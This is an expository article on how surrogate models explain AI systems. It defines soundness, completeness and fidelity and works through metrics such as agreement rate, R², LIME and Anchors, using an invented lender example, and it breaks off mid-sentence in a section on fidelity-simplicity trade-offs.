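# Soundness and fidelity of surrogate-model explanations of AI systems

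## What surrogate explanations are and what soundness and fidelity mean

A surrogate explanation explains a complex AI model using a second, simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. The complex model, called the *task model*, makes the predictions people use to decide, for example, which loans to grant or which patients to see first. It may be a neural network with millions of parameters or several hundred decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote. The simpler model, called the *surrogate model*, is typically a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. People who cannot follow the task model can read the surrogate instead, in the hope of learning what the task model does.

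That hope can fail because the surrogate describes the task model incorrectly or leaves out part of its behaviour. *Soundness* is the extent to which the statements in an explanation are true of the task model. *Completeness* is the extent to which the explanation covers everything the task model does. *Fidelity* is the overall match between the explanation and the task model, and includes both soundness and completeness. Researchers in explainable AI broadly share these ideas but use different terms for them, so the same percentage can appear as a measure of soundness in one paper and of completeness in another.

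### Fitting one model to another

A surrogate learns from the task model's outputs rather than from recorded outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid, that an ordinary predictive model would use. To build a surrogate, the developer runs a set of inputs through the task model, records the outputs, and trains a simple model to reproduce them. The inputs can be real cases or *perturbations*, which are altered copies of a real case that show how the task model responds to changes. A careful developer then tests the surrogate on new inputs. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted each surrogate to 3,000 perturbations and tested it on 4,500 others.

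The surrogate also depends on whether the developer records the task model's probabilities or only its decisions. Suppose the task model gives two applicants approval probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. If the developer keeps only the decisions, both applicants are recorded as approved, and the surrogate's training data doesn't show that one was only narrowly approved. Burger calls the decisions hard labels and the probabilities soft targets.

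Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, built surrogates for a music recommender from its hard labels. The recommender picked songs with 100 decision trees, too many for a listener to read, so the researchers trained a single decision tree on the labels that the 100 trees jointly gave to the training songs. They then trained an even simpler tree that used only one feature of each song.

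*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) traces the extraction of decision trees from neural networks, an early surrogate method, to work on shallow networks in the 1990s. Some early methods for extracting rules examined a network neuron by neuron. Others, called pedagogical, used only its inputs and outputs, as most surrogate methods now do. Such methods can therefore be used on a model whose owner allows queries but keeps the internals secret. The term "surrogate" now also covers much larger models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), for example, examines when open language models can serve as surrogates for closed ones.

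A surrogate should match the task model and also be small enough to read, but these two aims conflict. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of DeepRED, a method whose trees follow the original network closely but can grow quite large. A tree with thousands of branches may copy the network very well and still be too large to help anyone understand it.

### A lender's model

In an invented example, a lender's model approves applicants who have a guarantor, or who have both a high income and low debt, and rejects everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have low debt and 10% have a guarantor, and these traits are independent of one another. A developer fits a surrogate that approves applicants with both a high income and low debt and rejects everyone else.

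| Applicants | Share | Task model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, and both high income and low debt | 2.5% | approves | approves |
| Guarantor, but not both high income and low debt | 7.5% | approves | rejects |
| No guarantor, but both high income and low debt | 22.5% | approves | approves |
| No guarantor, and not both high income and low debt | 67.5% | rejects | rejects |

The task model approves 32.5% of applicants. The surrogate covers all applicants and gives the same decision as the task model for 92.5% of them, a figure known as the *agreement rate*. A much narrower explanation is "the model approves applicants who have a guarantor". This is wholly sound because it has no exceptions, but it covers only 10% of applicants and accounts for fewer than a third of the approvals.

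The income-and-debt rule is a *global* surrogate because the developer intends it to hold for all inputs. A *local* surrogate has to hold only near one chosen input. For an applicant without a guarantor, the income-and-debt rule would also be a perfect local surrogate if the neighbourhood contained only people without guarantors. For an applicant with a low income, heavy debt and a guarantor, the perfect local surrogate among people with guarantors is "approve".

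The global rule hides this difference. It agrees with the task model for everyone without a guarantor, but for a quarter of the people with one. Because few people have a guarantor, these disagreements barely lower the average agreement. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth over distinct regimes, which are groups of inputs that the task model treats differently. It recommends that developers state how they drew the neighbourhood and flag the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

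The 92.5% therefore depends not only on the two models but also on the *evaluation distribution*, the population of inputs over which agreement is averaged. If half of all applicants had a guarantor, the same surrogate for the same task model would score 62.5%. Burger defines fidelity as agreement under a specified distribution, and notes that the distribution used for testing can differ from the one used for fitting.

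A surrogate that matches the model on every point in a sample may still differ from it elsewhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates empirical fidelity, which is agreement on a finite set of points, from functional equivalence, where the two models give the same output for every input in the domain. For example, someone who tested the lender's surrogate on 20 random applicants would have about a one in five chance of finding no disagreement.

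### Models, attributions and examples

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, sort explanations by what they consist of, which is not always a model. A *model-based explanation* does consist of a model. This can be the task model itself if it is simple enough to read, and otherwise it has to be a surrogate. They cite a surrogate decision tree extracted from a model of type II diabetes risk, which let its developers compare patients from different providers.

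An *attribution-based explanation* scores input features by how much they contribute to a prediction. For an approved applicant, it might score the guarantor 0.7, income 0.2 and debt 0.1. An *example-based explanation* uses cases, such as a typical approved applicant or a counterfactual. A counterfactual is a version of the case changed so that the result is different. Markus and colleagues quote one from another diabetes model: if the patient's two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3, the score would have been 0.51.

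Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) draw nearly the same distinction in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and explain why it matters for measurement. A model-based explanation (they call it function-based) yields a prediction that can be compared with the task model's. An attribution is a list of scores, and a reader can't work out from "guarantor 0.7" whether the next applicant will get a loan. Calculating an agreement rate for attributions therefore requires an extra convention for turning scores into predictions.

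Model-based and attribution-based explanations overlap. LIME, the best-known local method, fits a small linear model around one input, and most of its users read that model's weights as attributions. Some surveys therefore list LIME as an attribution method. Markus and colleagues classify it as model-based because it produces a model, and one can always derive attributions from a model.

Surrogates are also uncommon among published explanation methods. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from major conferences that introduced an explanation method. Feature importance scores appeared in 27% of them, decision rules in 7% and decision trees in 4%, and some of those rules and trees were the task models themselves rather than surrogates.

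### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues took the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if every statement it can produce is true, and complete if it can produce every true statement. An explanation is sound to the extent that each of its components is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of that system ("the whole truth").

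They separated soundness and completeness because a designer can set each independently, as they did with their music recommender. To lower soundness, they explained the one-tree surrogate or the single-feature surrogate instead of the real 100 trees. To lower completeness, they left out some of what the recommender used. It relied on 15 listeners with similar taste, and the less complete explanations showed only ten or five of them.

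Markus and colleagues divide fidelity into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if it is correct, meaning truthful to the task model. It is complete if it describes "the entire dynamic of the task model", which they explain as giving enough information to compute the output for a given input. They pair fidelity with interpretability, which consists of clarity (a single rationale that is similar for similar cases) and parsimony (a compact form).

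Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, adopted the scheme and noted that some studies use the term "faithfulness" for fidelity. They added broadness, meaning how generally an explanation applies, and put it under interpretability, although it sounds much like completeness.

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) defines explaining as sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if explanations are available for the model's outputs on any inputs. Completeness here is a property of a way of explaining, not of a single explanation. For example, a lender that can give every applicant a one-line reason satisfies it, even though each reason describes only a small part of the model. The paper specifies what both properties mean for feature importance, counterfactuals and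 rules.

### Where the words clash

Markus and colleagues count every model-based explanation as complete, because a model gives enough information to compute an output for any input. Soundness is then the only part of a surrogate's fidelity that can vary, and they measure it as the percentage of predictions on which the surrogate matches the original model. By these definitions, the lender's surrogate is complete and 92.5% sound, but the rule "reject everyone" is also complete, and it is 67.5% sound.

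This is hard to reconcile with the first half of their own definition, because a surrogate that leaves out guarantors does not describe the entire dynamic of a model in which having a guarantor determines the outcome. Kulesza and colleagues ask how much of the system an explanation describes, and by that standard the surrogate is incomplete as well as partly unsound. The rule that every surrogate is complete also doesn't seem to fit Anchors, which Markus and colleagues list among the local surrogates. An anchor is a single if-then rule, such as "If the applicant has a guarantor, approve", which gives no output for the 90% of applicants without one.

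Nauta and colleagues use the same two mottoes but classify the agreement rate differently, so the lender's 92.5%, a soundness score in the other survey, is a completeness score in theirs. They call "nothing but the truth" correctness and divide completeness into two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal dynamic an explanation describes, and output-completeness is how well the explanation agrees with the model's predictions. The agreement rate measures output-completeness. They warn that it "is not evaluating correctness, although sometimes presented as such", because comparing outputs cannot guarantee that the surrogate follows the same reasoning as the model.

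Which classification is right depends on how a person reads the surrogate. If they read it only as a forecast of decisions, each of its statements has the form "the task model rejects this applicant", and the agreement rate is exactly the share of those statements that are true. Markus and colleagues are right about that kind of reader. If the person reads the surrogate as an account of why the lender turns people down, it also contains statements that the agreement rate does not test.

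The two properties are also easy to confuse because the same omission can make an explanation either incomplete or unsound, depending on whether the explanation covers the affected cases. "The model approves applicants with high income and low debt" is wholly sound and covers 25% of applicants. Adding "and rejects everyone else" extends the explanation to all applicants but makes it false for 7.5% of them. Both versions omit a rule about guarantors, which leaves the first incomplete and makes the second unsound. A surrogate that returns an output for every input is always like the second version, so its gaps show up as errors.

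A soundness score without a coverage figure can therefore make an explanation look much better than it is. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, calls the comparison of outputs "output faithfulness" and classes it under fidelity. It notes that some authors express the fidelity of an individual rule as precision, the share of covered cases that the rule gets right. By that measure the guarantor rule has a fidelity of 100% and scores higher than the surrogate, although it gives no information to nine in ten applicants.

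Several other usages are in circulation:

- "Completeness" in Gilpin and colleagues means describing a system's operation accurately, so that people can anticipate its behaviour in more situations. Markus and colleagues replaced this word with "fidelity" and kept "completeness" for something narrower. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) it means how well an explanation generalises to similar cases. Among attribution methods it can mean that the scores add up to the change in the model's output.
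- "Correctness" is soundness alone for Nauta and colleagues, and soundness plus completeness for Singh and colleagues.
- "Soundness" is interchangeable with faithfulness and correctness in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), where all three mean identifying the true cause of an event. For Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a sound explanation supplies sufficient information to explain a system's predictions causally, which is closer to what others call completeness.

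Subhash and colleagues found that inconsistent terminology is widespread. What some researchers call robustness, others call stability or even fidelity. For surrogates, though, they think the underlying idea is simple, because measuring faithfulness means comparing two functions. It is safest for readers to ignore the label and check what the researchers compared, and over which inputs.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

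Everything so far concerns how well the surrogate matches the task model. *Accuracy* is how well a model's predictions match what really happens. In engineering simulation, "fidelity" also refers to a match with reality. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) defines it as the accuracy with which a solver represents physical phenomena, and contrasts this with its use in explainable AI, where fidelity is measured against the model.

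A surrogate's fidelity does not determine how accurately it predicts outcomes. Suppose the lender's model is right about 80% of outcomes. The two models differ on 7.5% of applicants, and since there are only two possible decisions, exactly one of them is right about each of these applicants. If the lender's model is right about all of them, the surrogate's accuracy is 72.5%. If the lender's model is wrong about all of them, because guarantors turn out to be worthless, the surrogate's accuracy is 87.5%. Any figure in between is possible. In the 87.5% case, the surrogate is more accurate than the lender's model only because of the applicants for whom it misdescribes that model.

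In practice, a surrogate seems at least as likely to lose predictive accuracy as to gain it. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks on synthetic and real regression tasks, which involve predicting a number. In several settings, the surrogates closely matched the network's outputs but predicted worse than the network, and in some they also did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate can copy a network closely and still miss the behaviour that made the network worth using.

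Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers judge a surrogate by comparing its accuracy with the task model's. They object that this comparison doesn't show whether the two models get the same cases wrong. Two models that are each right on 80% of cases, with no errors in common, agree on only 60%.

A high-fidelity surrogate must also copy the task model's mistakes. Burger notes that it may reproduce errors and spurious relationships. People checking a model need a surrogate that shows them these faults. Markus and colleagues describe a readable model of pneumonia risk, built by Caruana and colleagues, in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk of dying. The researchers could see and correct the error because they could read the model. If a neural network had learned the same pattern, a faithful surrogate would have shown asthma as protective, and a doctor might well have dismissed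 the explanation as broken. A surrogate that got asthma right would have looked more sensible but hidden the network's error.

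## How soundness and fidelity are calculated

Most fidelity measures follow one recipe. The evaluator runs the surrogate and the task model on the same inputs, scores the gap between their outputs on each input, and averages the scores. With f for the task model and g for the surrogate, Subhash and colleagues write this as

fidelity loss = average over inputs x of loss( f(x), g(x) )

where the loss is any rule that turns two outputs into a penalty. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists accuracy, mean squared error and various distances among the penalties in use. None of these compares the two models' reasons.

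### Class labels

If the task model outputs a decision, the simplest penalty is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Turned round so that higher is better, this is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for classifiers, with three-level decision trees as surrogates. The result is only an estimate when it is calculated on a sample. The lender's income-and-debt surrogate agrees on 92.5% of all applicants, but on a random hundred it would usually score between about 87% and 98%.

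The agreement rate counts all mismatches equally. The income-and-debt surrogate never approves anyone the lender rejects, but it rejects 23% of the people the lender approves. Someone using the surrogate to decide whether to apply would care much more about that 23% than about the 92.5% agreement rate. Subhash and colleagues suggest using false positive and false negative rates for cases like this, where one kind of error is worse than the other.

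Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, built the measure into the fitting itself. Their method, BETA, produces a global surrogate made of if-then rules, and it counts errors rule by rule:

disagreement = sum over rules of (number of inputs that meet the rule's conditions but get a different label from the task model)

Disagreement counts an input twice if it falls under two wrong rules and omits it if it falls under no rule, so an empty set of rules has a disagreement of zero. Because leaving inputs uncovered can lower disagreement, the researchers added a reward for cover, the number of inputs that fall under at least one rule, and a penalty for overlap between rules. BETA maximises a weighted sum of these and two measures of simplicity, within caps on the number and length of the rules. Low disagreement is close to what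 Kulesza and colleagues call soundness, and cover is close to completeness.

When they reported results, Lakkaraju and colleagues went back to the agreement rate, which requires an output for every input. They gave uncovered inputs a default label, the task model's most common decision among the uncovered training cases. This can make an explanation that covers few inputs look better than it is. For example, the single rule "if the applicant has a guarantor, approve" has zero disagreement and covers 10% of applicants. The lender rejects three quarters of the rest, so the default is "reject". The agreement rate is then 77.5%, with 67.5 points coming from the default and 10 from the rule.

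### Numbers and probabilities

For a task model that outputs a number, such as a probability of approval, the usual penalty is the squared difference. Burger defines disagreement as

D(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over the evaluation distribution

The squared difference can rank errors very differently from the agreement rate. If the lender's model gives 0.51 and the surrogate gives 0.49, their decisions differ under a cut-off of 0.5, but the squared difference is only 0.0004. If the lender's model gives 0.99 and the surrogate gives 0.51, their decisions match, but the squared difference is 0.23.

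Burger also interprets the squared difference in terms of Brier loss, a common score for probability forecasts. Brier loss is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). If the task model's probabilities were exactly right, the squared difference would be the extra Brier loss a person should expect from using the surrogate's probability instead of the task model's.

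Averages of squared errors are hard to interpret, so some researchers take the square root, which puts the error back in the original units. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) calculates this over 50,000 synthetic inputs drawn from within a chosen radius of the explained input. Large errors still count disproportionately after the root is taken. For example, a surrogate that is off by 0.1 on every input gets the same score as one that is off by 0.5 on one input in 25 and perfect on the others.

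R² compares the surrogate's error with the variation in the task model's own outputs:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between surrogate and task model) / (sum of squared gaps between the task model's outputs and their average)

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² to measure local fidelity. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means that the surrogate did worse than always predicting the task model's mean output. R² can be very low even when the surrogate's errors are small, if the task model's outputs barely vary. For example, if the outputs have a standard deviation of one percentage point and the surrogate's root-mean-square error is two points, R² is −3, although an error of two points may be small enough in practice.

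For numerical predictions, Munoz and colleagues instead use a score based on relative error, which is 1 minus the average of |f(x) − g(x)| divided by the larger of |f(x)| and |g(x)|. Predicting 2 instead of 1 then lowers the score as much as predicting 2,000 instead of 1,000. If the two predictions have opposite signs, the fraction exceeds 1, so the score can fall below zero. They separately calculate the accuracy lost by switching to the surrogate, as the difference between the two models' accuracies divided by their mean. If the task model is right 80% of the time and the surrogate agrees with it 92.5% of the time, that figure could be anything from 0.10 (a loss) to −0.09 (a gain).

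### How LIME fits a local surrogate

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, minimises a weighted version of squared disagreement around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Describe the input x by components that a person can understand and that can be present or absent. For a text these are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
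2. Make altered copies of x by removing a random number of randomly chosen components.
3. Run the task model on each copy z and record its output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to x. The weight is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K non-zero weights to the recorded outputs, counting close copies more heavily.

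The formal objective is to find the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = sum over copies z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here πₓ(z) is the closeness weight from step 4, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to infinity for any linear model with more than K non-zero weights, so K is a hard cap.

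The lender's model is small enough to work this out by hand. Take an applicant with a guarantor, a high income and low debt. There are only eight ways to keep or remove those three traits, so the developer can query them all. If the weight halves with each trait removed, the best-fitting linear surrogate is

g = 0.15 + 0.56 × guarantor + 0.22 × high income + 0.22 × low debt

with each trait counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With a cut-off at 0.5, this surrogate makes the same decision as the lender in all eight cases, so its agreement rate is 100%. Its R² is only 0.60. A weighted sum can't express that income and debt matter only in combination, and only when there is no guarantor.

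For the applicant it is meant to explain, the surrogate gives 1.15, while the lender's model gives 1. LIME's objective does not require the two to match at x. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that LIME systematically misses the task model's output at x, and their own method requires a match there. In one of their examples, a model sets a borrower's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation splits this exactly into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 points for a short credit history.

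The weights also depend on how LIME defines "close". If all eight combinations count equally, the guarantor's weight rises from 0.56 to 0.75, and the other two weights become 0.25 each. Each set of weights is the best fit for its own neighbourhood, but a reader who sees only one set cannot tell that the other exists.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further weaknesses. First, the components may be unable to express what the task model responds to. For example, removing patches of an image won't reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. Second, the task model may be too irregular, even close to x, for any linear model to fit. They proposed estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user. This is better than showing nothing, but LIME used the same copies for fitting, so the estimate will tend to be optimistic. Testing on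 fresh copies, as Burger does, is safer.

### A single rule

Two years later the same researchers criticised LIME for leaving users to guess where an explanation stops applying. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, show a LIME explanation of a film review in which the word "not" counts towards a positive verdict. A user might carry that over to another review, where it would be wrong. Their alternative is a rule such as "if the words 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the model predicts positive", which has clear limits and which they score with two numbers:

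precision = share of the inputs covered by the rule that get the same output as x from the task model

coverage = share of all inputs that the rule covers

Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a set precision, which is 0.95 in their experiments. Computing precision exactly would mean querying the task model on every input the rule covers, which is rarely feasible. Anchors instead keeps sampling inputs until there is enough statistical confidence that the rule's precision is above or below the threshold.

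| Rule for approval | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor | 100% | 10% |
| High income and low debt | 100% | 25% |
| High income | 55% | 50% |

Precision measures the soundness of a rule, and coverage measures one kind of completeness. Neither score drops when a rule leaves out other routes to the same decision. For the applicant who has all three traits, the income-and-debt rule scores higher on the criterion because it covers more people, so the applicant would never learn that having a guarantor was enough for the same decision.

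Koriche and colleagues work with the complement of precision, which they call relevance error. In their loan example, a model approves someone whose income and debt ratio both meet certain limits. A relevance error of 0.02 means that 2% of the applicants who also meet both limits get a different decision. They contrast this with fidelity error, the average squared gap over all inputs, and prove a link between the two. For a linear surrogate that uses k features and matches the task model at x,

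relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

For such a surrogate, relevance error covers the inputs to which the surrogate gives the same value as it gives x. A higher σ, which is a different quantity from LIME's σ, means that the evaluation inputs cluster more tightly around x. With two features, the multiplier is 4 if all inputs count equally and 1.1 if σ is 3. Good average fidelity close to x is therefore strong evidence that an explanation of this kind is sound there, much stronger than good fidelity over the whole input space.

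### The choice of evaluation distribution

Which of two surrogates scores higher can depend on the evaluation distribution. For example, the lender's income-and-debt surrogate could be compared with one that approves applicants with a guarantor and rejects everyone else. The table shows how often these two surrogates, and two rules that ignore the applicant, agree with the lender's model in two populations.

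| Surrogate | 10% have a guarantor | 50% have a guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if high income and low debt | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Approve if guarantor | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Reject everyone | 67.5% | 37.5% |
| Approve everyone | 32.5% | 62.5% |

The ranking of the first two reverses, although neither they nor the lender's model has changed. They tie when exactly a quarter of applicants have a guarantor.

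A developer who makes perturbations by switching each trait on or off at random will produce the second population, however rare guarantors are in reality. Testing on these perturbations would favour the guarantor surrogate, while testing on real applicants would favour the other. Burger argues that no single neighbourhood suits every purpose. The real population is right for someone who wants to know how the lender treats its current applicants, but someone asking what would happen if applicants changed their circumstances may need the artificial one.

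Perturbed inputs can also be less realistic than any input the task model will receive in use. To test a rule about an image, Anchors keeps the patches named in the rule and fills the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the resulting images are quite unrealistic. In one of them, the model identifies a beagle under water with high confidence.

Precision also depends on the population. The rule "high income" has a precision of 55% among the lender's real applicants and 75% if half of them have guarantors. A rule without exceptions has 100% precision in any population, and a surrogate that matches the task model on every possible input has 100% fidelity in any population. But a result such as "92% fidelity" is incomplete unless the paper names the population.

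### Why a score needs a baseline

An agreement rate of 77.5% is only 10 percentage points higher than the 67.5% a surrogate would score by rejecting everyone. The more lopsided the task model's decisions, the less a high agreement rate shows about the surrogate. If a model rejects 97% of applicants, the rule "if the applicant was born on a Tuesday, reject" will have a precision of about 97% and pass the Anchors threshold.

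Burger's remedy is Target-Model Skill, which compares the surrogate's disagreement with that of a reference predictor r on the same inputs:

Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A score of 1 means an exact match, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means that the surrogate is worse than the reference. For yes-or-no decisions coded as 1 and 0, D is just the share of mismatches. If the reference is "reject everyone", which disagrees with the lender on 32.5% of applicants, the two surrogates score

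income and debt: 1 − 0.075 / 0.325 ≈ 0.77

guarantor: 1 − 0.225 / 0.325 ≈ 0.31

The first surrogate scores 15 points higher in agreement and 0.46 higher in skill. The difference in skill better indicates how much more it conveys about the lender's model.

The reference has to be chosen carefully because it affects the score. In his own experiment, Burger used a constant equal to the task model's average probability over the inputs used for fitting. If the reference is instead the average over the evaluation inputs, Target-Model Skill equals R². For the lender, that reference is a constant forecast of 0.325, and the scores drop to 0.66 and −0.03. The guarantor surrogate is now slightly worse than the constant because squared error penalizes its confident mistakes more heavily than the constant's moderate errors.

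In the population where half the applicants have a guarantor, "approve everyone" is the better of the two trivial rules. The income-and-debt surrogate has a skill of exactly 0 relative to that rule.

Skill is also undefined when the reference is perfect, because the formula then divides by zero. This can easily happen with local surrogates. For example, the lender approves every applicant with a guarantor, so always predicting "approve" is a perfect reference for that group. Reporting the raw disagreement alongside the skill score, as Burger does, covers such cases.

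### Breaking the average into regions

A baseline doesn't show where a surrogate fails. For that, Burger divides the evaluation distribution into separate regions and writes the total disagreement as a weighted sum:

total disagreement = sum over regions of (share of inputs in the region) × (average disagreement within the region)

For the income-and-debt surrogate, splitting applicants by whether they have a guarantor gives

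0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.075

The guarantor surrogate makes all its errors in the other group, so its overall error rate is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The ranking reversed because the regions' shares differ between the two populations, while the error rates within each region stay the same. If a developer publishes these regional rates, readers can calculate the score for any population, at least as far as the chosen regions capture the differences between populations.

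This breakdown matters more for local surrogates than for global ones. In Burger's experiment, the area right around x held only 4.3% of the inputs in the local test, so even a large error there hardly changed the average. He recommends reporting agreement across the neighbourhood, near x, and at x itself. The regions can also be groups of people. Subhash and colleagues use the term "homogeneity" to describe whether an explanation is equally faithful for different groups, and connect it to fairness when the groups differ by traits such as race or sex.

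### Explanations that give no predictions

Attributions are not predictions, so any fidelity score for them depends partly on how the evaluator converts them into predictions.

In one convention that Subhash and colleagues describe, the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring features, resets the others to a baseline value, and runs the task model on the result. The attribution passes if the output hardly changes. For the applicant with all three traits, if the guarantor scores highest and the other features are reset to low income and high debt, the lender's model still approves the applicant, as it should. But if the baseline is high income and low debt, the model approves the applicant whichever feature scores highest, so any attribution passes. Another convention, local infidelity, treats the scores as slopes. The evaluator multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's score, adds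 the products, and compares the total with the actual change in the task model's output.

In their 2020 survey, Markus and colleagues found no metric for the completeness of attributions, or for the soundness or completeness of example-based explanations.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, set conditions for the added step. They studied explanations of image classifiers in terms of concepts, such as a car's tyres or windows, each with a score for its importance. To test such an explanation, an evaluator must choose a surrogate that turns the concepts and scores into a prediction, and a metric that compares this prediction with the classifier's. Kumar and Ahuja ask for three things:

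- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the output.
- It should use every part of the explanation, since the test can't detect errors in a part it ignores.
- The metric should compare the outputs for all classes, and not only for the one the classifier picked.

Two earlier measures failed all three conditions. Both used the concepts to rebuild the classifier's internal representation of the image, then fed that into the classifier's final layer. Neither used the importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja instead propose a sum of the concepts weighted by their importance scores.

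They checked the measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They built a perfect explanation from the weights of the classifier's final layer, then randomised its importance scores, and then its concepts as well. One of the earlier measures gave a perfect score to the version with random importance scores. The other, which trains an extra neural network to do the rebuilding, did even worse. One of its two versions gave 9% agreement on the top class for the perfect explanation and 98% for the completely random one, evidently because the extra network had learned to predict the classes by itself.

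The weighted sum ranked the three explanations correctly, but it was guaranteed to give the perfect explanation a perfect score because it has the same form as the final layer. The method also doesn't extend to earlier layers. The result for random importance scores is more informative. With those scores, the surrogate still picked the same top class as the classifier 97.5% of the time, but a comparison of their full outputs showed that it misplaced 86% of the probability.

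## Mathematical limits on sound, complete and simple explanations

The best score a surrogate can achieve depends on how long the developer allows it to be. The lender's model is small enough that anyone can check every short surrogate and find the best possible scores. For larger models, researchers have proved more general but much less precise limits.

### Soundness and coverage

Suppose the developer may mention only one condition. "The model approves applicants with a guarantor" is always true but covers only 10% of applicants. To cover everyone, the developer has to add "and rejects everyone else", which is true of only 75% of the rest and brings overall agreement down to 77.5%. No other surrogate with one condition does better over the whole population, but there is a compromise between the two:

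| Explanation with one condition | Applicants covered | True of those covered |
|---|---|---|
| Approves applicants with a guarantor | 10% | 100% |
| Rejects applicants without a high income | 50% | 90% |
| Approves applicants with a guarantor and rejects everyone else | 100% | 77.5% |

With only one condition, the developer can't improve on any of these in one column without losing something in the other.

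Anchors makes this choice by fixing the required precision in advance. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. For an applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor, it can add "high income" and then "low debt", each of which raises the precision and halves the coverage. Only the rule with both conditions passes the usual threshold, but a developer who accepted 50% precision could stop at "high income" and cover twice as many people.

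On real data, coverage can be very low. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on predictions of income, reoffending and loan defaults, using three models for each task. When they applied the rules to new people, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and average coverage, the share of people a rule applied to, ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Both minimums came from a neural network that predicted reoffending.

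LIME's linear models face the same trade-off. A simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to everyone was right between 66% and 81% of the time. The researchers then let this user predict only when the linear model's output was above a cut-off, which they tuned to match the precision of Anchors. Coverage fell to between 1.5% and 21.6%, and neither method had consistently higher coverage. Real users could not have copied this strategy, because the researchers tuned the cut-off on the test data.

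Developers can also make a rule more precise by adding conditions. In the income data, the model gave one man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his details would have changed the prediction, so his rule needed nine conditions. A rule that lists every detail of a person always has perfect precision for a deterministic model, but it covers hardly anyone else. *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), accordingly names effort as a third property of an explanation, alongside coverage and precision.

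It can be hard to tell which of two methods is better when their coverage differs. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) examines simple models that answer some inputs and pass the rest to a black box. An earlier comparison picked one model per method, and on a dataset of spam emails a rule list was slightly less accurate than its rival but covered considerably more. The researchers compared rule lists with trees at the same coverage and found no evidence of a difference. Accuracy in this work means matching real outcomes, but comparing surrogates by precision alone would have the same flaw.

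### Fidelity and simplicity

If the surrogate must cover everyone, the remaining choice is between fidelity and length. These are the best surrogates for the lender's model at each length:

| Conditions | Best surrogate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reject everyone | 67.5% |
| 1 | Approve if guarantor | 77.5% |
| 2 | Approve if high income and low debt | 92.5% |
| 3 | Approve if guarantor, or if high income and low debt | 100% |

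Together they form a *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no alternative can beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. The rule "Approve if high income" is not on the frontier, because it agrees with the lender only 72.5% of the time and is no shorter than the guarantor surrogate.

The guarantor condition appears in the second and fourth rows but not the third. A reader therefore can't assume that a short surrogate contains the most important parts of a longer one, or that a condition it omits has little effect.

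In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a surrogate by its complexity, fidelity and coverage (the size of the region where it has to imitate the model). They point out that a developer can fix some of these and study or optimise the others. For example, a developer can fix the region and look for the most faithful linear model with at most k features, or require a minimum fidelity and see how complexity changes with the size of the region.

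The alternative to a fixed limit is a penalty. *Context-Adaptive Inference* states the design goal in this form, which for the lender's surrogates could be

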